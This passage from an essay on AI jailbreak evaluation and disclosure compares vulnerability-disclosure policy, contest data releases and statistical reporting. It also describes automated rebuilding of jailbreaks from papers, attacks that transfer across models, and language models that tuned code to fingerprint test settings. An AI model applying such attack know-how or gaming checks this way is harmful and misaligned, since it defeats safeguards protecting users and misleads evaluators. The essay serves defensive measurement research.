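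The half-life of jailbreaks matters most, but the evidence from deployed systems does not establish it. Even a good measurement for published jailbreaks would probably underestimate the half-life of secret ones, because developers learn about many attacks through publication. The essay cites an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years. Jailbreaks may not last nearly as long, because developers often replace models and attacks carry over unevenly to new ones.

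The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. It assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards when they discover an attack, but acknowledges that some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. An attacker has less reason to hurry when a developer is slow to patch.

If some attackers are saving their attacks for a later model, the public record understates what they can already do, and a long period without new jailbreaks is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Model versions would also be harder to compare. If several groups waited for the same powerful model and used their saved attacks soon after its launch, the success rate would jump, and an evaluator could easily blame the new model for weaknesses that its predecessor had shared.

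## Whether and when to publish attacks

A researcher who finds a working attack and has no wish to use it must still decide whom to tell, how much and when. Publication helps attackers and defenders alike. Software security researchers have argued about this since the 1990s, when some grew tired of waiting for slow developers and began posting flaws on public mailing lists. They distinguish three policies:

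- **Full disclosure.** The finder publishes at once, whether or not a patch exists, and sometimes includes instructions for exploiting the flaw.
- **Coordinated disclosure.** The finder tells the developer privately and publishes when the patch is ready. Many people call this "responsible" disclosure, a name that advocates of full disclosure dislike.
- **Delayed disclosure.** The finder also starts with a private report, but sets a deadline for publication. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), describes the best-known example. CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between finders and developers, gave developers 45 days, with extensions for difficult repairs.

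### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate traffic. They chose 328 software flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A patch for a published flaw appeared to reduce attacks by 0.48 per computer per day.

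Both estimates contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from an average of 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation uses +1.96 for this change instead of −1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day and the effect of patching to almost nothing. The remaining publication effect comes from the first period, when secret flaws drew an average of 2.38 attacks with a standard error of 2.22.

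The regressions in the same paper are inconclusive. In one, publication adds 0.11 attacks a day and a patch adds another 0.17. In another, which controls for time since publication, patching a known flaw removes about 31 attacks a day, even though published flaws without a patch drew fewer than one a day on average. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, so a few popular targets could easily dominate the results.

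The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, and 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches help attackers work out how to exploit a flaw. Developers may also have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers most wanted, which would produce the same pattern.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They took files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and searched older download records for each file's first appearance. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days.

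These attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The number of new malicious files exploiting each flaw rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day.

The size of the jump is partly an artefact. An attack that starts with a handful of targets can multiply a thousandfold with only modest growth in absolute numbers, and the method can't find early files that Symantec never identified as malicious. Still, the pattern resembles the sudden decay described earlier, in which a few people use an attack quietly for months before many people use it at once.

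Disclosure also puts pressure on developers. Ozment cites work by Arora and others which found that immediate publication made developers patch faster and more likely to release a patch at all. But *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 1,593 flaws on 8.4 million computers, found that a computer can stay exposed after a patch is released because it has a second copy of the program, or another program that shares the faulty code, while its owner typically believes the problem is fixed.

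### Rescorla's doubt

Disclosure makes sense only if finding flaws is useful in the first place. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether it is. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw. If the researcher publishes it along with a patch, attackers will exploit the computers whose owners are slow to install the patch. If the researcher stays silent, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case, users suffer a period of private exploitation, and then public exploitation once someone notices. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost of intrusions only if

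p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public,

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw and the two costs are those of private and public exploitation. At p = 50 percent, private exploitation has to cost more than public exploitation for disclosure to pay. At 10 percent, it has to cost more than nine times as much.

Rescorla thought private exploitation usually did less harm than public exploitation, because fewer attackers take part and a careful system owner soon catches one of them. He also thought rediscovery was unlikely. His data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, which would mean that there were too many flaws for researchers to deplete. Two people searching at random among so many would seldom find the same one.

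The replies mostly disputed the assumption about rediscovery. In a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected that Rescorla had put its probability too low. Ozment then measured how often it happened and found that, of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004, at least 14 (7.7 percent) had two or three independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because a second finder was counted only if they reported the flaw before Microsoft released the patch. Ozment suggests that searches overlap partly because researchers use similar tools, and partly because many people look for a newly discovered type of flaw in the same popular products.

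A rate of 7.7 percent would not by itself defeat Rescorla's argument, since private exploitation would still have to cost 12 times as much as public exploitation. But that rate covers only the months it took Microsoft to write a patch. If the chance were 7.7 percent in every three-month period, it would reach 62 percent after three years, and private exploitation would have to cost only about 0.6 times as much. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on how long the flaw would otherwise stay secret, and on whether attackers find the same flaws as the researchers who report them. In 2017, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, a news report on a RAND study, still listed the rate of rediscovery among the main unknowns in the debate.

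Later studies also cast doubt on the idea that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported, 62 percent had been there from the start, but the rate of reports for the old code declined. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the data to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code, so the improvement seems to depend on old code staying in use long enough for people to repair it.

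### Where AI differs from software

AI developers replace models every few months, so they rarely keep old code, in this sense, for long. A new model may have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked. Finding and fixing attacks one at a time is therefore less likely to exhaust the supply of attacks than it was for OpenBSD, which strengthens Rescorla's doubt.

Disclosure is also easier to justify for AI models that companies run themselves than for ordinary software. Much of the harm from publishing a software flaw comes from owners who don't install the patch. A company that runs its own model can change the filters for all its customers at once, and attackers can't compare the old and new code to see what it fixed. If the company acts quickly and the fix works, publishing the attack afterwards should do little harm. Neither advantage applies to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

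It is harder to tell whether the fix works. A software patch can remove the faulty line of code, and an exploit that depends on that line fails however an attacker rewrites it. But a filter that blocks one prompt may let through the same idea in other words. In the earlier example of the new assistant, attackers still succeeded ten times as often after the patch as they had before anyone posted the attack. Publishing an attack after a patch like that still leaves the system's users worse off.

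An attack can also work on models from several companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a template from the Agent Red Teaming contest in which the attacker only has to fill in the harmful task. The template succeeded on 45 to 58 percent of the goals on three Google models, and on 33 percent on one model each from Cohere and Meta. A finder who told only Google would leave Cohere and Meta unprepared for publication. Shared code causes the same problem in software, and Ozment cites a theoretical result by Cavusoglu and others that no disclosure policy can guarantee a patch from every developer when a flaw affects several.

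Nobody has measured how often people independently rediscover AI attacks. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, each of the four most successful templates was used by only one participant, which suggests that the rate may be low even among hundreds of people attacking the same models for the same prizes. However, the organisers grouped attacks by template, so two people who had the same idea but worded it differently might not count as a match.

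### What contest organisers released

Organisers of public contests have to make this decision for thousands of attacks at a time. Three of them chose differently:

| Contest | Open to everyone | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | Every submission, with labels, and the contest's code | None of the submissions |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | The test kit without the attacks, plus 95 attacks on Qwen | Each company gets the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models; UK and US government institutes get everything |
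| Agent Red Teaming | Test cases (planned) | A private leaderboard (planned) |

Abdelnabi and colleagues released 208,095 different prompts from 839 participants in LLMail-Inject, including the failed ones. Unlike a list of successful attacks, failed attempts show researchers what a defence stopped and let them study how people searched for attacks that worked.

The risk was also lower than one would expect from the numbers, because readers can learn techniques from the submissions but no dangerous information. The techniques are still somewhat useful to attackers, since the contest's emails also worked on several newer models.

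Dziemian and colleagues were much more cautious with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The organisers published 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks, about 1 percent, and chose ones that had not worked on any closed-source model. Other researchers can run their own attacks in the published test kit, or ask the organisers to test a model on the full benchmark. The organisers also plan to hold new contests every quarter, so that the benchmark doesn't depend on old attacks staying secret.

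This selection protects users of commercial models, but it makes the public attacks a poor test of robustness. Resisting all 95 shows only that a model resists attacks that other closed models also resisted. An attack that failed on every closed model during the contest may still work on a later one.

The restrictions on sharing between companies also mean that some companies do not receive attacks that are likely to work on their models. The attacks that transferred best were those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model. Under the stated rules, its developer, Anthropic, receives them, but OpenAI and Google do not. The government institutes have the full set and could warn the other companies. Giving every company the full set would help them all defend themselves, but each would then hold working attacks on its rivals' products, and the set could leak from more places.

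Zou and colleagues said a private leaderboard for the Agent Red Teaming benchmark would prevent misuse and stop developers from overfitting to known attacks. They planned to refresh it with attacks from later contests. Their paper still describes the most common strategies and prints shortened examples of attacks that beat one of the most robust models in the contest. Most research papers on attacks do something similar, so it matters how much of an attack a reader can rebuild from a description.

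### What a description gives away

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns papers about jailbreaks into working programs. One language model reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan and sends back corrections. The program then runs on the same target model and set of requests as in the paper, with the same judge where possible. If its success rate is more than 10 points below the published one, another program looks for the cause and tries to fix it.

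The system rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points and were higher about as often as they were lower. The system had both the paper and the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks, but only the paper for the other eight. Across the individual results for those eight, the published success rate averaged 90 percent and the rebuilt rate averaged 86 percent.

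Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks that had public code, once with access to the code and once without. The average success rate was 86.3 percent with the code and 66.5 percent without, compared with 77.0 percent in the original papers. The gap was about 5 points for two of the attacks and 49 points for the most elaborate one, which runs over several turns of conversation. The average gap probably overstates how much code usually helps, because the selection favoured attacks whose rebuilt versions had improved most on the originals.

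Withholding an attack's code gives limited protection, and less than it once did, because a program can now reproduce in half an hour a method that might have taken a reader days. Such a program most helps the people most likely to be put off by programming.

These experiments do not measure how much withholding the working text protects systems. Many jailbreak papers print their prompt templates, and the planning model had instructions to copy any template word for word. A researcher could test the effect of withholding by giving the system three versions of each paper: the original, a copy without prompts or examples, and a short summary of the idea. The success rates of the rebuilt attacks would show how much each level of detail contributes.

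The closest existing evidence comes from the attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote from descriptions of the LLMail-Inject families. They succeeded 18 percent of the time against one of the two models tested. That rate is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can try a dozen times, though some of the attacks might have succeeded even if GPT-5.4 had not seen the descriptions.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, which gives some idea of how long published methods stay useful. On GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, the average success rate was 29.5 percent. Six methods never worked, including two from 2023. But one method from October 2024 succeeded on 78 percent of requests, more than a year after publication, and a newer one reached 94 percent. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the average success rate was only 9 percent, but one method succeeded 82 percent of the time.

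Publication evidently doesn't guarantee a fix. For an attacker with the whole collection, the highest success rate matters more than the average. The requests came from AdvBench, and success rates might be lower for more dangerous requests, where developers concentrate their defences.

Defenders can use the same system. An evaluator could add each new attack to a test within an hour of its publication, instead of weeks or months later. Fang and colleagues built the system for this purpose but acknowledge that it also makes misuse easier.

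### Reporting flaws and paying for them

Software researchers can usually find out where to send a report and what will happen next. For AI systems, the arrangements are less developed. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes:

1. Researchers would submit flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules while testing, so that developers can reproduce and rank the reports more easily.
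2. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
3. A shared system would pass each report on to everyone the flaw may affect.

The last proposal is a central system for reporting attacks that transfer between companies' models. A finder who has tested one model may not know which others are vulnerable, and has little reason to contact ten developers separately. But a central system would hold a large collection of working attacks. It could reduce this danger by first sending developers only a general description and a way to test for the flaw, then giving the full text to those who confirm that they are affected.

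Many developers also pay for reports. In the software market that Bilge and Dumitras described in 2013, security firms paid up to $10,000 for an exploit, and developers paid up to $60,000 for one against a difficult target. Secretive buyers might pay up to $500,000. Because developers offer less than these buyers, their bounties mostly attract people who would rather not sell to the highest bidder.

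Some AI bounties also require secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get past its safeguards on biology, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Secrecy makes sense for attacks that could help someone build a weapon. But if the agreement has no end date, the developer has no publication deadline pushing it to fix the weakness, and outsiders can't check whether the fix stops variants of the attack. A developer could keep most of the protection by withholding only the prompts and letting the finder publish the date of the report, the type of weakness, and the results of a retest.

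### Publish now, later or never

Openness clearly benefits measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues could criticise a published set of harmful requests only because they could read it, and Golchin and Wetter could find near-duplicates in AdvBench for the same reason. Shared attacks also let small developers test defences that they lack the resources to test from scratch, and developers find a public attack difficult to ignore.

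None of these benefits requires immediate publication of the full text. An invented example illustrates the value of a delay. Suppose an attack works half the time until the developer patches it. If the finder publishes it, readers make 1,000 attempts a day. If the finder reports it privately, there is a 5 percent chance that another group already has it and makes 100 attempts a day.

| Finder's choice | Developer's response | Expected successful attacks before the patch |
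|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Patches in 3 days | About 1,500 |
| Reports privately | Patches in 30 days | 75 |
| Reports privately, with no deadline | Patches after two years | About 1,800 |
| Reports privately, publishes after 45 days | Ignores the report, then patches in 3 days | About 1,600 |

Reporting an attack privately is by far the best choice if the developer responds, even ten times more slowly than it would to a public attack, but the worst if the developer does nothing for two years. A 45-day deadline for publication limits that risk and has only a small downside, and the threat of publication may prompt the developer to act before the deadline.

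If variants of the attack still succeed once in 20 attempts after the patch, readers making 1,000 attempts a day will succeed 50 times a day. Within a month of publication, they will have matched the 1,500 successes that the finder prevented by waiting. For AI systems, the quality of the fix may therefore matter more than its timing. It would be sensible for finders to ask for tests with reworded attacks and on other companies' models before releasing the full text. Attacks on harmless stand-in goals need less caution, while working attacks on biological or chemical safeguards may never be suitable for general release.

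Better data could shift this balance in either direction. If rediscovery is common, secrecy protects few people, and early publication looks better. AI companies are well placed to find out, because attacks on a hosted model pass through their own servers, which gives them a more complete record than software developers have ever had. When a researcher reports an attack, the company could search its logs for earlier uses of the same method and publish the share of reports for which it finds any. The search would miss attacks that people had developed on other models or were saving for later.

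Evidence that developers neglect private reports would also favour earlier publication. Gathering that evidence would require a public list of when each developer received a report and when the reported attack first failed on a retest. Bounty programmes could publish this list without revealing any prompts.

Longer delays would be easier to justify if published attacks kept working in new forms after a patch, or if readers could do little with a description alone. Researchers could test this using attacks with harmless goals. After the developer had patched a batch of attacks, the researchers would publish a random half in full and only describe the other half. They would then ask new attackers to use whatever was public, and compare how often the attackers succeeded with each half over the following months. If publishing the full text made little difference, there would be no reason to withhold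 it.

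## How evaluators can account for what attackers already know

Evaluators can record what was publicly known about attacks when they ran a test, and test again when that changes. The statistics for doing this are established, and evaluators already replay old attacks and test with attackers who adapt. Publishing the results side by side, with a statement of what each group of attackers could see, is only a proposal, as are several of the methods below for keeping a test useful over time.

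### What a clean result supports

If 1,000 independent attempts on a system all fail, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.3 percent, because at that rate all 1,000 would fail only 5 percent of the time. For n failed attempts, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With the same confidence, the chance that the system withstands k further attempts is at least 0.05^(k/n), or 97 percent for ten more attempts after the first 1,000.

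This limit applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. If someone outside the test publishes a working attack after attempt 900 of 1,000, only the last 100 attempts could come from people who have read it.

| Clean attempts by the attackers in question | Upper limit on success per attempt | Lower limit on the chance of withstanding ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, before any attack is public | 0.3% | 97% |
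| 100, if every later tester has read the attack | 3.0% | 74% |
| 10, if one later tester in ten has read it | 26% | 5% |
| None, if no tester has read it | No limit | No limit |

If a published attack works but testers record no successes in ten tries after its publication, the most likely explanation is that they weren't using it. An attack that succeeds half the time would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

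Similar attempts also raise the limit, because they provide only as much evidence as a smaller number of independent attempts. For 1,000 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the limit nearly doubles to 0.57 percent. This correction is approximate, so Kaur recommends publishing both the exact limit for the raw count and a limit from a statistical model of the clustering.

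Readers also need to know what the evaluator counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

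### The evidential ceiling

To measure how much a result should change readers' minds, which an upper limit doesn't do, Kaur compares the hypothesis that a system has a higher rate of harmful responses with the hypothesis that it has a lower rate. The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds between these hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget.

In Kaur's worked case, an evaluator sends 520 prompts to find out whether the rate of harmful responses is 0.1 percent or half that. The chance of seeing no harmful responses is 59 percent at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower one. If the evaluator initially considered the two rates equally likely, a clean result should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 44 percent. One harmful response would have raised it to 61 percent.

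The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent, a clean result cuts the chance of the higher rate from 50 to 7 percent. For very rare failures, enlarging the benchmark becomes impractical. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate over one half its size if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence for such rare failures.

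Skilled attackers can raise the ceiling. Suppose a red-team campaign would break a weak system 90 percent of the time and a strong one 10 percent of the time. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward the strong system by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1 percent case. If the same team would break the strong system 85 percent of the time, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. For its failures to be informative, a team therefore has to succeed much more often against weak systems than against strong ones, and a high success rate alone isn't enough.

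To estimate the first of those rates, Kaur recommends a positive control, a system the evaluator knows is weak. After a patch, the old version is an obvious choice. The evaluator could give informed attackers both versions without saying which is which. If they usually beat the old version and rarely beat the new one, the patch has probably helped. If they can't beat the old version either, their failure against the new one is little evidence that the patch worked.

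### When two success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. They liken violating this condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for.

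Finding out whether a system improved requires testing both versions with the same attackers. Comparing a launch test by uninformed attackers with a later test by informed ones is therefore not coherent for that purpose, but it makes sense as a measure of how users' exposure has changed.

A comparison between two versions can be invalid even if the same judge scores both. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and the judge correctly classifies about 80 percent of each system's responses. The measured rates are 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second, because most of the judge's errors are missed successes on the first and false alarms on the second. A patch that changes how a model words its refusals could change the judge's errors in this way, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking them separately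 for each system and attack method.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much such choices can change a result. They tried eight attacks on three small open models. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded on 96 percent of requests when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but on 2.7 percent when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. That moved it from first place to last among the eight. In many of the supposed successes on one model, the model had merely translated the request back into English.

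The number and arrangement of attempts also affected the results. On one model, a rewriting attack beat a fictional-scenario attack by 64 to 32 percent. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five candidate responses, the rewriting attack lost by 16 to 66 percent. They had also reduced the number of separate searches for the rewriting attack, so the response limit alone may not explain the reversal. They recommend recording every attempt, which would let later evaluators apply a new judge to old responses.

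### A report with four figures

Instead of a single attack success rate, an evaluator could report four:

| Figure | What the attackers have | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed attackers | Access to the system, but no record of attacks on it | Resistance to newcomers |
| Replay of known attacks | The text of published attacks, which they resend unchanged | Whether those attacks still work |
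| Informed attackers | The public attack history, and freedom to adapt | Effective robustness |
| Newly written attacks | A fixed set, by people who share no attacks with the developer | Whether the fixes extend beyond known attacks |

Each kind of test already exists. Gray Swan's contest organisers replay attacks, UK AISI's experts adapt theirs, and Xu and colleagues wrote new goals to check for memorisation. No report gives results for all four kinds of test on the same version of a system, with the same goals, budget and judge.

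Jain and colleagues show why attackers should be compared over the same number of attempts. Their attackers succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of battles on the first attempt and in 8.3 to 19.0 percent within 15 attempts. Much of that increase could come from repeated attempts rather than adapting, because 15 independent attempts with a 1 percent chance each would succeed 14 percent of the time. Their three leading attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone, so an evaluator should use several kinds of attacker.

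Evaluators should also report, with each figure, the test dates, the number of attempts allowed and what the attackers could see. For informed attackers, they might write: "We tested version 2.1 from 1 to 14 June, allowing ten attempts per goal. Attackers could see all attacks posted by 31 May, including the system's responses, but had no description of its filters."

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 independent trials for each figure, each with one goal and ten attempts, and gets these invented results:

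| Figure | Trials with at least one success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed attackers | 4% | 1% to 10% |
| Replay of known attacks | 6% | 2% to 13% |
| Informed attackers | 22% | 14% to 31% |
| Newly written attacks | 15% | 9% to 24% |

The system's effective robustness is 78 percent for a budget of ten. Informed attackers succeeded 18 points more often than uninformed ones, with a margin of error of about 9 points. If the evaluator assigned people to the two groups at random, that gap estimates how much the history helps an attacker. The replay figure is low because most published attacks no longer work word for word, but the history evidently still helps people find new ones. Newly written attacks may have succeeded more often because the developer fitted the defences to known ones, or because the new attacks are better. Running the attacks on an older version of the system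 would help to tell which explanation is right.

If an evaluator can run only one new test, the one with informed attackers is probably the best choice. Replaying known attacks takes far fewer resources, but a system can pass that test just by blocking their exact text.

### Adaptive attackers and ordinary users

A system that blocks everyone would score perfectly on all four figures, so the report also needs to measure how much the defences hinder ordinary users. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for this called D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model). It treats attackers and ordinary users separately and scores whole sessions instead of single prompts, because an attacker can use each response to improve the next attempt.

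The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never succeed during a session. The session completion rate is the share of ordinary users who get through a session without being blocked. D-SEC combines them into one score:

score = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer puts on ordinary users. Suppose one defence stops 96 percent of attackers and lets 85 percent of users finish, while another stops 90 percent and lets 97 percent finish. The stricter defence wins if λ is 0.2 and loses if it is 0.5. Developers can reasonably choose different weights, so an evaluator should publish both rates as well as any combined score.

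Pfister and colleagues, from the security company Lakera, tested the framework with Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Over five weeks in late 2024 they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players, whom they randomly assigned to different models and tasks. The hardest level combined three defences, and everyone who reached it had already beaten each one separately. Only 2.9 to 6.4 percent of them beat the combination, depending on the task. Knowing how to get past each part of a defence was therefore not enough for most players, though some may have lost interest.

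The attacker failure rate measures effective robustness only if the evaluator fixes the attackers' budget and gives them the attack history. Gandalf players decided for themselves when to give up, so their budget was not fixed.

Defences can adapt during a session too. Pfister and colleagues calculated that, with the combined defence, ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75 percent of the attacks that got past the individual checks. They applied the rule to recorded sessions, so players had no chance to adjust to it. A real attacker might probe more cautiously or open a new account.

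The harm to ordinary users depends on how often the system flags harmless prompts. In a session of 20 prompts, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would end about one session in 1,000, while a rate of 10 percent would end about one in three. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but they probably cluster among people whose work sounds suspicious, such as security researchers, who would lose their sessions much more often than average.

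Counting blocked sessions also misses some of a defense's drawbacks. Instructing the model to guard the password made its answers to ordinary requests shorter and changed their content, even when nothing was blocked.

### Plotting success against attempts and time

A success rate for ten attempts doesn't show what happens after 100. The evaluator can plot the share of goals achieved against the number of attempts, with separate curves for uninformed and informed attackers. A logarithmic scale for attempts makes both small and large budgets easy to read. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends choosing the budgets before the test so that nobody can pick a flattering point afterwards. It also recommends publishing confidence intervals and the rule for what happens when an attack succeeds early, and warns that the curve depends on the attack method and the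 judge as well as the model.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding a baseline curve for the same requests without an attack. When they asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests once, their stricter judge counted no successes. When they asked each request 100 times at a common default setting, it counted at least one success for half of them. An informal manual check put the share at about 42 percent. An attack that needs 100 attempts should therefore beat the baseline at 100 attempts, not at one.

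Feng and colleagues also use the curve to predict how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. These predictions can be sensitive to α, the constant that sets how fast the share of unbroken goals declines. If 100 attempts per goal leave 60 percent of the goals unbroken, their formula predicts that breaking 90 percent would take 3,600 attempts per goal if α is 0.5, but about 39,000 if it is 0.3. The forecast also assumes that attackers don't learn, so it suits the curve for uninformed attackers better.

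A second plot can show success against time since a working attack became public. It needs two lines, one for the deployed system and one for a frozen copy of the launch version. These invented figures are for informed attackers with ten attempts:

| Days since publication | Latest change to the deployed system | Success on frozen copy | Success on deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | None | 5% | 5% |
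| 3 | None | 80% | 80% |
| 14 | Patch on day 10 | 85% | 12% |
| 60 | Patch on day 10 | 90% | 30% |
| 75 | New model on day 70 | 90% | 18% |

The evaluator should mark each update with a vertical line and break the curve there, because the points on either side belong to different systems. The deployed system didn't change between days 14 and 60, so the rise from 12 to 30 percent comes from better attacks, apart from sampling error. On day 75, the gap between 90 and 18 percent shows how much the developer's changes help against current attackers. Without the frozen copy, a reader would see only that attack success had risen from 5 to 18 percent since before publication, and might conclude that the new model was weaker than the old one.

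The developer would have to provide the frozen copy, under controlled access.

### Slowing the wear on a test

Repeating these tests gives developers more chances to fit their systems to them. Evaluators have several ways to slow this down, and each has a cost:

| Method | What it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse feedback | What a developer learns from each score | Readers can't see small changes, and developers get less help with repairs |
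| Limits on submissions | The number of scores a developer sees | Some versions go untested |
| Ladder-style release | Scores that aren't clear improvements | The board hides declines and small real gains |
| Private attacks | Training on the text of the test | Outsiders can't check the items |
| Retiring exposed attacks | Credit for blocking known text | Fewer items until someone writes new ones, and a break in the series |
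| Regular new contests | Reliance on old attacks | Prize money, and attackers whose skill changes between rounds |

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a formula for the first two. If a developer receives k bits of feedback in total from a test of N independent items, with each result scored from 0 to 1, then with probability 1 − β no reported score flatters the system by more than

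√(((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, and the evaluator wants to keep this error within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. If the evaluator reports only whether each version beat the previous best, the developer gets 20 bits of feedback, and the evaluator needs about 3,500 attacks. Reporting the overall success rate to the nearest percentage point requires about 19,000 attacks, and reporting it separately for ten types of attack requires about 185,000. Cutting the number of versions from 20 to ten roughly halves the 19,000. Detailed feedback can therefore greatly increase the number of attacks needed, although these figures assume the worst case and ordinary development seems to do much less damage.

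An evaluator can also restrict which comparisons a leaderboard supports. Allouah and Duchi show that if users compare systems on one criterion at a time, instead of weighting the criteria freely, a leaderboard can include many more criteria before it needs as much data as it would to answer every adaptive question. Users who care about a particular mix of risks then get no reliable ranking for that mix.

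The MLCommons benchmark keeps its attacks private, which makes it less transparent. Maple and colleagues publish overall grades, results for each type of harm averaged across systems, and the judge's error rates. They withhold the names of the attacks, the prompts, the code and each system's results by type of harm. One member organisation has reviewed the attack code, and authorised auditors can see the full evidence under controlled conditions, but outsiders can't check whether the requests are harmful.

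Maple and colleagues withheld the detailed results partly for secrecy and partly because they had decided to publish such sensitive figures only with margins of error. The current version can't provide those margins because its judge makes too many mistakes and it has only 24 original requests for each type of harm.

**When to retire an attack.** Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Rigor and Reality* that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a safety benchmark, and no equivalent of the notices programmers get when a software library is out of date. They interviewed five benchmark developers, some of whom didn't know whether anyone was using their work. The interviews were about changes in what counts as harmful, not leaked test items, and five people are too few to represent the field.

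*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that researchers kept using intrusion-detection data sets for more than a decade, although these had become obsolete within two years. It argues that the risk of developers tuning a model to a benchmark grows as the benchmark ages and more material about it becomes public.

A sensible rule would be to move an attack from the hidden set to the replay set as soon as it becomes public or the developer has seen it. The evaluator would then run the old and new hidden sets on the same frozen system. If that system does 6 points worse on the new set, the new set is about 6 points harder for that system, and readers can allow for this when comparing later scores. The adjustment may not hold for a very different system.

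New contests need a similar link, which a frozen model entered in every round could provide.

### Attacks that developers can't predict

Hiding a test helps less if developers can guess what is in it. Gallego studied this with programs for graphics processors. Three leading language models repeatedly revised the programs, and an automated loop kept each revision that ran faster on the measured settings. Nobody told the models to cheat. The final programs then ran on a setting that the search had not used.

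Of 53 programs that had become faster on the measured settings, 16 were no faster on the hidden one. Gallego attributes nine of these failures to "fingerprinting", where a program was tuned only for the exact settings in the test. Two more programs gave wrong answers on the hidden setting, and three relied on strategies that suited only the measured data. The last two failures were harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement there.

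The task descriptions for three tasks had accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and some models wrote special code for it. Those programs passed the hidden test, so the 30 percent failure rate understates the problem. Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure. All four cases of special code that depended on the disclosure disappeared when it was removed. One program that had run 2.3 times as fast as the original on the hidden setting now ran at 0.7 times the original speed. However, the overall pass rate stayed the same.

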